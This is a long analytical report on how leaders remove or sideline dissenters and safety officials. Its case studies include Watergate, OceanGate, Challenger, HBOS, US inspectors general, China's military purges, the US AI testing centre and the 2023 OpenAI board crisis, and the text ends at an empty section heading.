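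Myerson accepts that some rulers escape this discipline, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who abused their courtiers and spread enough suspicion to stop them from acting together. He treats these cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged the leader. This view may understate the danger to people already working for such a leader, because the model's protection comes mainly from their freedom not to join.

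### Waiting for someone else to object

Insiders who know about a removal, dislike it and could stop it may still let it happen. Suppose any one of several executives could save the head of safety's job by objecting in public. They would all be glad if someone did, but whoever objects will lose the chief executive's favour, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it.

*Let George Do It* describes this as the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann devised in 1985. Let b be what each person gains if someone objects, c the cost to the person who does, and n the number of people who could. If everyone is equally likely to object, each is torn between speaking and waiting only when the chance that all the others stay silent equals c/b. The chance that nobody objects is then

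(c / b)^(n / (n − 1))

If objecting harms an executive half as much as stopping the dismissal would benefit them, two executives both stay silent 25% of the time, and ten all stay silent 46% of the time. Giving the executives more power doesn't solve this, because even if any one of ten could stop the dismissal alone, each could still wait for one of the other nine to do it. Senior people also often have more pay and status to lose.

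What an objector loses matters more in this calculation than the number of people. If that loss rises to 90% of the gain, two executives both stay silent 81% of the time, and all ten members of a group of ten stay silent 89% of the time. A leader who can punish objectors severely can therefore benefit from free-riding even in a small group.

Laboratory experiments only partly support the theory. In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, people helped immediately when they were alone, but acted later and less often in larger groups. Yet the person in need got help sooner in larger groups, which the theory had not predicted. *Yes, I'll do it* (2019) tested groups of between three and about 100 people. As groups grew, individuals' willingness to volunteer neither rose nor fell steadily, and a higher cost discouraged volunteers only in the smallest groups. Participants also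 risked small sums, not their careers, so their behaviour is not a safe basis for predicting an executive's.

Stopping a determined leader usually takes more than one objector, and the objectors may disagree about how to act. Two executives might both want to keep the head of safety in the job, but one would threaten to resign and the other would rather appeal quietly to the board. Kaire (2024), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that conflicting interests can leave seemingly powerful members of an authoritarian regime unable to agree on when or how to challenge its leader. If that holds for companies too, board members and shareholders will be less able to restrain a chief executive than their seats and shares suggest.

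### The Saturday Night Massacre

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon had to turn to three officials to remove Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair, which began when men working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices. Cox worked in the Justice Department under Attorney General Elliot Richardson, who had pledged not to interfere with Cox's decisions and had agreed that Cox could be removed only for "extraordinary improprieties".

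Cox demanded tapes of Nixon's conversations in the Oval Office and won in two courts. Nixon told him to accept transcripts instead, and Cox refused. Nixon ordered Cox's dismissal on Saturday 20 October, as the legal-affairs site Lawfare recounts. Richardson resigned rather than carry out the order. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Ruckelshaus said that he had resigned, but the White House said that it had fired him.

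The solicitor general, Robert Bork, thereby became acting attorney general. In his *Letter Directing the Acting Attorney General To Discharge the Director* (1973), Nixon ordered Bork to dismiss Cox and said he expected the department to continue the investigations "with full vigor". Bork dismissed Cox that evening, and the White House announced that it had abolished Cox's office.

Richardson's pledge helps explain why he refused and Bork didn't. In his resignation letter, quoted in the Southern Illinoisan, Richardson told Nixon that he respected Nixon's reasons but could not carry out the order after such "firm and repeated commitments". Bork had made no such commitment. He later explained that he thought the president had the right to dismiss Cox, that someone would eventually do it, and that further resignations would have left the department without leaders. Richardson and Ruckelshaus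 had encouraged him to stay.

Bork's posthumous memoir, *Saving Justice* (2013), adds that Nixon afterwards promised him the next vacant seat on the Supreme Court. Nixon resigned before he could keep the promise. Bork did not say this was why he complied, but it was the kind of promise Myerson's captains should worry about, because its value depended on Nixon staying in power.

The refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours because Nixon needed just one signature, and after each refusal the law allowed someone else to sign. If each official in such a line has a 70% chance of refusing, whatever the others do, the president gets his signature 30% of the time with one official, 66% with three and 83% with five. Everyone in the line has to refuse to stop him, and the last person knows that the earlier refusals will have achieved little if he complies. He may also think, as Bork did, that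 his own refusal would only do more damage.

But Nixon didn't get what he wanted from the dismissal. Public protest was so strong that he agreed within days to hand over the disputed tapes, and within two weeks the administration named a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. Cox's staff had stayed at work, so Jaworski inherited both the people and the evidence. In July 1974, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Nixon could not withhold the recordings. Facing impeachment, he announced his resignation on 8 August, as the ABA Journal's *October 20, 1973* recounts.

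It is uncertain how much of this the refusals caused. *An Original Model of the Independent Counsel Statute* attributes Jaworski's appointment to the "firestorm of public protest", and the loss of two senior officials in one evening surely made that protest stronger. But many people might have protested even if Richardson had complied, because Cox had explained his position on live television that afternoon and two courts had already backed him. Few safety officers have that kind of publicity and court support, or a Senate pledge like the one behind Cox.

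### What makes refusal cheaper

A public promise can make it easier to refuse an order. To comply, Richardson would have had to break his word to the Senate, so he could explain his refusal in a sentence. A personnel manager who has made no such promise has to argue that this particular dismissal is wrong, probably without having seen the evidence.

Secrecy makes refusal riskier because people can't count on allies who don't know what is happening. Confidentiality agreements can prevent a dismissed person from telling colleagues why they left. Colleagues also learn less from an absence like that of Myerson's courtier at a company with high turnover. If somebody leaves a safety team every month, the others learn little from one more departure.

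Even when everyone has heard about a removal, they may not know what their colleagues think of it. Suppose ten researchers all object to a dismissal, and each would threaten to resign if at least four others did the same. If the chief executive tells each of them privately, all ten may conclude that they are alone and stay quiet. If they hear it together and several object, the rest learn that others share their view, and all ten may make the threat. Acting together in this way depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

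Removing people one at a time also weakens resistance. For example, a team of nine might be able to block a risky release if at least five members refused to run the tests. A chief executive who dismisses all nine at once has to explain herself to the board, the press and the rest of the staff. If she instead lets one contract lapse every two months, each departure seems too minor to fight over, and after the fifth, the remaining four are too few to block the release. In the coalition model, people would resist the first departure because they foresee the rest, but real colleagues often can't foresee them, because one lapsed contract could have many innocent explanations.

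A quick removal gives opponents no time to find each other, which matters most when the target could strike back. But speed also hurt Nixon, because it put three departures into a single evening and the public saw them as one event. When an adviser has no power to retaliate, the leader may do better to go slowly.

How someone refuses an order also affects the next person who receives it. Richardson gave his reasons in writing, and anyone could read them within a day. An official who objects just as strongly but says he is leaving for family reasons gives his successor no sign that there was anything to refuse.

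## How have governments and hazardous industries removed or sidelined dissenters?

Archibald Cox's dismissal was unusually public. Leaders more often remove a dissenter through a private meeting, a reorganisation or an unexplained transfer, and outsiders learn the details only if an accident, a lawsuit or an inquiry reveals them.

### Dismissing one person at OceanGate

OceanGate, a small American company, sold trips to the wreck of the Titanic in an experimental submersible called Titan. David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, was responsible for the safety of crew and passengers. In January 2018, the chief executive, Stockton Rush, asked him to inspect Titan before the engineers handed it over to his team.

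Lochridge's report listed many defects. His biggest worry was the carbon-fibre hull, which nobody had scanned for internal flaws. OceanGate planned to rely on sensors to detect the sound of breaking fibres, but he thought they might give only milliseconds of warning. Rush and other managers argued with him for about two hours the next day, and the company then dismissed him.

A few months later, OceanGate sued Lochridge, saying that he wasn't an engineer, hadn't been hired to do engineering work, and had refused to accept the lead engineer's assurances. It also accused him of disclosing confidential information. Lochridge, who had complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, countersued for wrongful dismissal. The two sides settled before the end of the year and he dropped his complaint, so no court decided why OceanGate had dismissed him.

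Titan imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and four other people. The Coast Guard's investigators published their findings two years later (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025) and blamed Rush more than anyone else. They found that he had ignored repeated warnings, and that many people who raised concerns were threatened with dismissal or a lawsuit (Deliso, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, 2025). The technical failures included a window rated for a depth of 650 metres on a vessel that repeatedly went down to about 3,800, according to The Jerusalem Post.

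Much of the evidence about how OceanGate treated critics comes from former employees, who told a public hearing in 2024 that the company silenced critics and routinely put profit before safety (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). Some of them had fallen out with Rush, who died in the accident and could not respond. But Lochridge had put his objections in writing five years before the accident, so they did not come from hindsight.

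Lochridge didn't inspect the hull that failed, though. OceanGate found a crack in the first hull in 2019 and built a replacement, also from carbon fibre. Lochridge had only been able to advise Rush, but Tony Nissen, the engineering director whose work Lochridge had criticised, testified that he stopped Titan from going to the Titanic with the damaged hull, and that Rush dismissed him too afterwards, in the same year.

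Rush needed very little help to do this because he controlled the company, and no regulator required OceanGate to employ anyone in Lochridge's post or to have Titan certified.

### Overruling the engineers at Thiokol

A leader who needs a favourable technical judgement can also press the experts to change theirs and, if they refuse, go to their superiors. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning because the forecast was much colder than for any previous launch. They feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals between booster sections, and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest at any earlier launch.

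NASA managers challenged this advice in a teleconference, and Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to discuss it privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without asking the engineers to vote, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching.

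In Boisjoly's account, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, NASA accepted the new recommendation without probing it and asked for a signed copy. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a vice-president in Utah signed instead. NASA required a signature from the company, not from McDonald specifically, so his refusal was as easy to get around as Elliot Richardson's. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

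The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that the decision to launch was flawed. The officials who made it didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that nobody had invited a safety specialist to the prelaunch teleconference.

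The managers defended the launch by saying that the engineers' data were inconclusive. Hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a much warmer launch, so temperature alone didn't explain the damage. This was a reasonable technical point but a poor argument for launching. As Boisjoly complained, NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but that night it expected them to prove that it was unsafe.

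Thiokol sidelined the two most prominent objectors only after the accident. McDonald and Boisjoly had told the commission about the argument the night before the launch. By May, the company had moved both men into jobs with no direct contact with NASA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. "I was not demoted," McDonald testified. "They just took my people away." Rogers was indignant and said the two should be promoted.

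Charles Locke, Thiokol's chief executive, told Congress in June that the company had advised its employees to speak the truth and was proud of those who had testified. By then McDonald was directing the task force responsible for verifying the redesigned booster. He later credited his position to members of Congress, who had threatened the company's contracts. But Boisjoly went on leave that summer, said that colleagues had shunned him, and never returned to the job.

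The reassignments could not have affected the launch, but they could have discouraged other employees from talking to the inquiry by showing what happened to those who did. They were also easy to undo, because both men still worked for Thiokol and the company needed its customer's money.

### Reorganising a post away at HBOS

HBOS, a large British bank, hired Paul Moore in 2002 and made him head of group regulatory risk. His team checked whether the bank's executives were following the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator. In 2004, the team examined the pressure on staff at Halifax, the bank's retail arm, to sell more products.

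Moore says he warned the board and its audit committee that HBOS was "going too fast", and that the chief executive, James Crosby, personally dismissed him that November. Kamakura's *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* reprints Moore's 2009 memorandum to Parliament, in which he complains that Crosby gave responsibility for risk to a sales manager who had never worked as a risk manager.

Crosby told a parliamentary commission on banking in 2012 that a reorganisation had made Moore's job redundant, in an explanation published by the journalist Ian Fraser. Moore told The Herald that this was impossible, because the regulator required banks to have someone in his role. Both could be partly right, since a bank can abolish a particular job and give its required duties to someone else. The regulator's rule would then preserve the function without protecting the person who had performed it.

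After Moore complained, the FSA wanted someone to examine his claims, and the accounting firm KPMG did. *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* dates KPMG's report to April 2005. According to Crump (2012), in *KPMG faces FRC investigation over HBOS work*, KPMG cleared the bank and concluded that Moore had lost his job because of personality clashes with executives.

KPMG was also HBOS's auditor, so it was judging a client that paid it large fees. Moore later asked in the Sunday Herald why the bank's auditors had been looking at his allegations at all. This conflict of interest doesn't prove KPMG wrong, and Moore may have been difficult to work with, as its witnesses apparently thought. But executives are likely to clash with anyone who keeps telling them to slow down, so a "personality clash" may simply be that disagreement.

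The British government had to rescue HBOS in 2008. When Moore's memorandum became public the following February, Crosby was deputy chairman of the FSA, the regulator that had dealt with Moore's complaint. He resigned from that post and denied the allegations.

UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) summarises the parliamentary commission's report, published the same year. The commission blamed the bank's senior management and board, and found that its risk managers had low status compared with the people running its divisions. It estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent whatever happened to its funding.

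These findings support Moore's general warning better than they support his account of his dismissal. They show that HBOS took too much risk and gave its risk staff too little authority, but they don't establish Crosby's motives in November 2004. Moore's best-known review covered retail sales, while the losses that caused the bank to fail were elsewhere. If he had kept his job, he might have made the bank more cautious in general, or spent the next four years in disputes about retail sales at Halifax.

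### Dismissing the inspectors general

On the night of 24 January 2025, four days after President Donald Trump returned to office, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. These officials investigated waste, fraud and abuse at departments including defence, state and labour. The emails were a couple of sentences long and cited "changing priorities".

Congress had tried to prevent this by adding a 30-day notice rule to the Inspector General Act in 2008 and, after Trump removed several inspectors general in 2020, a duty to give detailed reasons for each dismissal. The notice period gives legislators time to question the reasons and gives the inspector general time to finish a report or hand over evidence.

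In January 2025, the White House dismissed inspectors general without the required notice and gave them all the same reason. Trump told reporters that such dismissals were common and that some of the inspectors general hadn't been doing their jobs. Ronald Reagan had set a precedent by dismissing all the sitting inspectors general when he took office in 1981, although he later rehired some and the notice rule didn't yet exist. Trump kept a few, including the justice department's Michael Horowitz, whose criticism of the FBI had pleased many Republicans.

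Eight of those dismissed sued. In September 2025, Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law. But she refused to give them their jobs back, because he could have removed them again after giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. Eight months after the emails, they were still out of work. A rule that only delays a dismissal is hard for a court to enforce once a leader has ignored it, because the court can restore only the delay.

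The mass dismissal of inspectors general is by itself poor evidence of retaliation, because the administration was only four days old and the people the White House removed were investigating very different things. The dismissal of Paul Martin, the inspector general for the foreign-aid agency USAID, in February 2025 is more suspicious, because it came the day after he published a report criticising the administration's dismantling of the agency.

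### Losing the legal protection itself

Members of independent agencies used to have a stronger safeguard than inspectors general. A 1914 law allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt removed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, and told him that they disagreed about the commission's policies. Humphrey died the following year, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt.

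In March 2025, Trump dismissed another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming she had done anything wrong. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could do so (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the FTC commissioners' protection from removal violated the constitutional separation of powers.

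The decision probably applies well beyond the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* predicts that it will invalidate similar protections at other commissions that use executive power, for instance by suing in federal court, issuing binding rules or ruling on claims. A president could then dismiss members of those commissions over a disagreement, without needing a pretext.

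The Federal Reserve is an exception. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, alleging that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. She sued, and a district court kept her in her post. The Supreme Court preserved the Federal Reserve's independence in *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as Slaughter's case (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*). Legal protection changes what a leader has to allege, since Trump could remove Slaughter over his priorities but needed to accuse Cook of misconduct.

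*Slaughter* doesn't directly settle whether the notice rule for inspectors general is constitutional, because that rule limited only how a president could dismiss them, not the grounds for doing so. But government lawyers had already argued that the rule interfered with the president's power, and the ruling strengthens that argument.

### Dismissing American officers and military lawyers

An officer can lose a command for taking bribes, working against the leader, or opposing a policy. A corruption charge should rest on evidence of payments, and a disloyalty charge on evidence of secret contacts or disobeyed orders. If the charge is opposing a policy, there should be evidence of a plan or finding the officer resisted. Leaders often blur these accusations, partly because "disloyal" can describe anyone who disagrees.

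On 21 February 2025, Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, praising him but giving no reason. Before becoming defence secretary, Pete Hegseth had said Brown should be removed because of his support for diversity programmes. The same evening, Hegseth announced that he was replacing the head of the navy and the air force's second-ranking officer, and asked for nominations for the posts of top military lawyer in the army, navy and air force.

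The judge advocates general are military lawyers who advise commanders on matters such as whether an order or an air strike is legal. Hegseth explained their removal by saying he didn't want them to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. He did not accuse any of them of blocking a particular order, and nobody has produced evidence that one had. His explanation is unusually direct evidence that he removed people because of objections they might make in future. His defenders can argue that some military lawyers had become too cautious, and that a civilian leader is entitled to advisers he trusts.

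Federal law forbids defence officials to interfere with the judge advocates general's independent legal advice, but it does little to keep a particular officer in the post. A defence secretary can still seek to replace a lawyer whose advice is unwelcome, and the successor will know why the post became vacant.

Later dismissals had other apparent motives. In April 2025, General Timothy Haugh lost his job as head of the National Security Agency. The activist Laura Loomer said she had urged Trump to remove him for disloyalty, and the White House gave no evidence that he had been disloyal. In August, Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, citing a loss of confidence. Two months earlier, the agency had produced a preliminary estimate that American air strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump insisted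 they had destroyed it. The timing suggests a link, but officials haven't confirmed one.

The government didn't accuse any of these officers of corruption. Most seem to have lost their jobs over policy, suspected disloyalty or an unwelcome judgement, but the government explained so little that it's hard to say which. Five former defence secretaries, who had served presidents of both parties, asked Congress to hold hearings on the February dismissals, but none of the officers got their posts back. An American general removed from a post usually retires, because three- and four-star ranks are tied to particular jobs and an officer who doesn't get another such job soon loses the rank.

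### Investigating China's generals

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed more senior military officers than any recent predecessor, and his government almost always accuses them of corruption. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. The commission had seven members when he began his third term as party leader in October 2022.

Li Shangfu was the first member removed, losing his posts as defence minister and commission member in 2023. The party expelled him the next year for giving and taking bribes. In October 2025, it expelled two more commission members, Miao Hua and He Weidong. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left Xi and one other member, Zhang Shengmin, whose job was to investigate corruption in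 the armed forces.

The corruption charge is plausible, because officers have bought promotions and taken bribes on weapons contracts for decades, and Zhang Youxia once ran the department that buys weapons. But widespread corruption also lets a leader choose whom to punish. In 2023, that department asked for information about corrupt purchasing, but only since October 2017, shortly after Zhang had left. If he took bribes there, as later reports alleged, someone chose not to investigate them until 2026.

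The military's newspaper also accused Zhang and Liu of disloyalty, saying they had trampled on the system that gives the chairman the final word on military matters. This might mean that they built up their own following, ignored instructions or merely argued too much. Some analysts think Zhang disagreed with Xi about how quickly the army should prepare for a war over Taiwan, but nobody outside the leadership has seen a document recording such a dispute. Policy disagreement is therefore the explanation with the least evidence, though the party would also have the most reason to hide it.

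Zhang and Liu were among the few Chinese commanders with combat experience, which they gained in the border conflict with Vietnam. Xi might have judged that able generals with their own supporters were too dangerous to keep, as the model of the ruler and his lieutenant predicts. But the same facts fit an honest anti-corruption campaign that eventually reached the top, and because the investigation is secret, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Some foreign observers believed the false charges when Stalin purged the Red Army.

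### Did anyone remove the head of the US AI testing centre?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models. Between April and July 2026, the department chose two directors for it. The first was Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. While he was completing the paperwork to start, officials decided on "a different direction" and appointed Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration. This is the department's account, as reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

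The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes a dismissal instead, and says that the director, Burns, was "hired and then fired within days". If Burns had started work, this was a removal. But nobody has reported that he objected to anything, and his connection with Anthropic is the more obvious explanation. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models.

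Fall, by contrast, appears to have resigned in July, after about three months, rather than been removed. The department confirmed the resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and an official said that it had always meant the appointment to be temporary. In April, the department had praised the scientific leadership he would bring and hadn't described the appointment as temporary. That inconsistency is a reason for doubt, but it isn't evidence that anyone forced him out. Fall hasn't publicly claimed that, and the first-hand reports describe neither a warning from him nor a demand that he leave.

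Even so, the centre's independence weakened around the same time. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. The head of its parent institute was running both organisations. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally.

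CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to transfer three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the agency's leaders should be closer to decisions about AI. The move could increase their influence and perhaps the agency's budget, which is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But if they can't publish test results, an official who dislikes a result can keep it from the public without dismissing anyone.

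### Comparing the methods

Most of these cases are well documented because something went badly wrong or the dismissed person fought back. Quiet ways of sidelining dissenters are therefore probably more common than the record suggests, and less often followed by disaster. The cases also differ in how much a reversal could achieve. Thiokol could give McDonald his staff back within weeks, but Parliament's findings about HBOS came more than eight years after Moore lost his job, when the bank was no longer an independent company.

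| Method and example | What the leader needs | How visible it is | How easily others can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss one person (OceanGate) | Control over the job and, if the person sues, money for lawyers | Low, unless the person speaks out | Hard, because a settlement usually pays the person without restoring the job |
| Overrule an expert, then reassign them (Thiokol) | A more senior person willing to sign | Very low, since pay and rank can stay the same | Easy while the person still works there, but the original decision may be irreversible |
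| Reorganise and replace (HBOS) | A business reason and a successor whom the board and regulator accept | The new structure is visible, but the motive isn't | Hard once the successor has settled in |
| Dismiss many people at once (inspectors general) | Formal power to dismiss, and officials to fill the gaps | Very high | Hard if a court won't reinstate them |
| Remove the legal protection (*Trump v. Slaughter*) | A majority on the highest court | Very high | Very hard, because it takes a later ruling or a constitutional amendment |
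| Relieve a senior officer (United States) | Authority over appointments, and usually the Senate's approval of a successor | High, though the reason may stay secret | Possible in law but rare, because the officer usually retires |
| Open a corruption investigation (China) | Control of investigators, courts and the press | The accusation is public, but the evidence is secret | Almost impossible while the leader stays in power |
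| Leave a post vacant and restrict publication (CAISI) | Inaction by whoever fills the post, and staff who obey | Low at first | Easy, if someone with authority appoints a director and lets the staff publish |

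## What did the 2023 struggle over OpenAI's board show?

The OpenAI struggle differed from most of those cases because the leader's critics had the formal power to dismiss him, rather than the reverse. They dismissed him in November 2023, but five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

Much of what is known about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, answered questions under oath in October 2025, and other witnesses testified at the trial in spring 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and a jury rejected his claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict didn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's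 chief executive.

### A board of six

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited return, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors had a duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most work) benefits humanity. They had no duty to make money for investors, and OpenAI had told investors to think of an investment as something like a donation. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

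No shareholders elected these directors. They chose new members themselves, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive or remove a fellow director.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so if Brockman supported him, Altman needed only one more director's support to keep his job.

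The board had nine members at the start of the year, but three left before the November vote: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's. A text message in the trial exhibits indicates that in February, after Musk's plans for a rival AI company had become known, Altman told Zilis to leave. If all three had stayed and backed Altman, he would have won the vote by five to four. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a board on which most directors weren't obviously friendly with Altman.

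### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues published an academic paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise. The three suggested that the launch of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to cut corners, and they praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot. Altman objected that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, especially while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as ordinary scholarship.

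Accounts differ on what Altman did next. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to earlier press reports, the alleged lie was that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. Someone familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that he had handled the matter clumsily but hadn't tried to manipulate anyone.

Sutskever testified that he had sided with Altman about the paper. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, had discussed with Altman whether Toner should be asked to leave, and had at one point supported asking her. So the objection to the paper was probably not just a pretext Altman invented to get rid of a critic, though he may still have misrepresented McCauley's opinion.

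Toner's departure alone wouldn't have saved Altman's job, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had three of the five votes. But if a supporter of Altman had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three and he would have stayed.

### Sutskever's memo and the vote

Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He testified that he didn't tell Altman about their discussions because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

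Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One allegation directly about safety was that Altman had misled Murati about whether the company's lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought a new model called GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed releases. When a lawyer representing OpenAI questioned him, Sutskever said he had never asked Kwon about this and didn't know whether the model had gone to the panel or whether Altman had opposed sending it there. He also hadn't spoken to several other people named in the memo, because it "didn't occur" to him.

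These admissions show that Sutskever checked his evidence poorly, but not that it was wrong. Murati herself gave similar evidence at the trial. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others.

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day, a Friday, they told Altman and removed Brockman from the board. In a public statement, they said that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company within hours.

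### Five days in November

Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never received a clear explanation, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to bring Altman back. The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the merger and that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks soon ended.

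Meanwhile, Murati exchanged dozens of texts with Altman about how he might return. At one point, Altman offered to walk away if that would help. Late on Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, and that OpenAI's staff could join them.

On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. More than 750 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and Murati's name came first. Sutskever signed too. At the trial, he called his change of sides a "Hail Mary" because he had thought the company would otherwise be destroyed.

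Even then, the board's critics had no legal means of removing it. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could outvote Sutskever three to one. Murati had told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone left, but late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

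Fortune (2026) describes Toner and McCauley as "ousted". They formally resigned, but staff had demanded their resignations in a letter and Altman's return depended on a new board, so their departures count as removals. Altman also made concessions, accepting an outside review of his conduct and going without a board seat until the following March. Sutskever left the company in May 2024. Unlike his departure from the board, this may have been his own choice, since he testified that he had an idea better suited to a new company.

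### What the outside review concluded

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for a committee consisting of Taylor and Summers. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, and that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary also criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

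This clears Altman of less than it might seem to, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for many things that don't oblige it to do so, and the summary didn't say whether he had lied. Trust also can't be neatly separated from safety, because directors who can't measure a danger themselves depend on executives to describe it honestly. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test whether a model was safe, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

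Some staff complained that they had no confidential way to speak to the lawyers. If they were right, anyone who provided damaging evidence took the risk that Altman, who was running the company again, might find out. The complaint makes the number of interviews less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that anyone kept quiet. OpenAI didn't publish the full findings, so outsiders couldn't compare the evidence with the conclusion. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, but he felt too far removed from the investigation to say whether it had been sound.

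### A check removed, or a dismissal mishandled?

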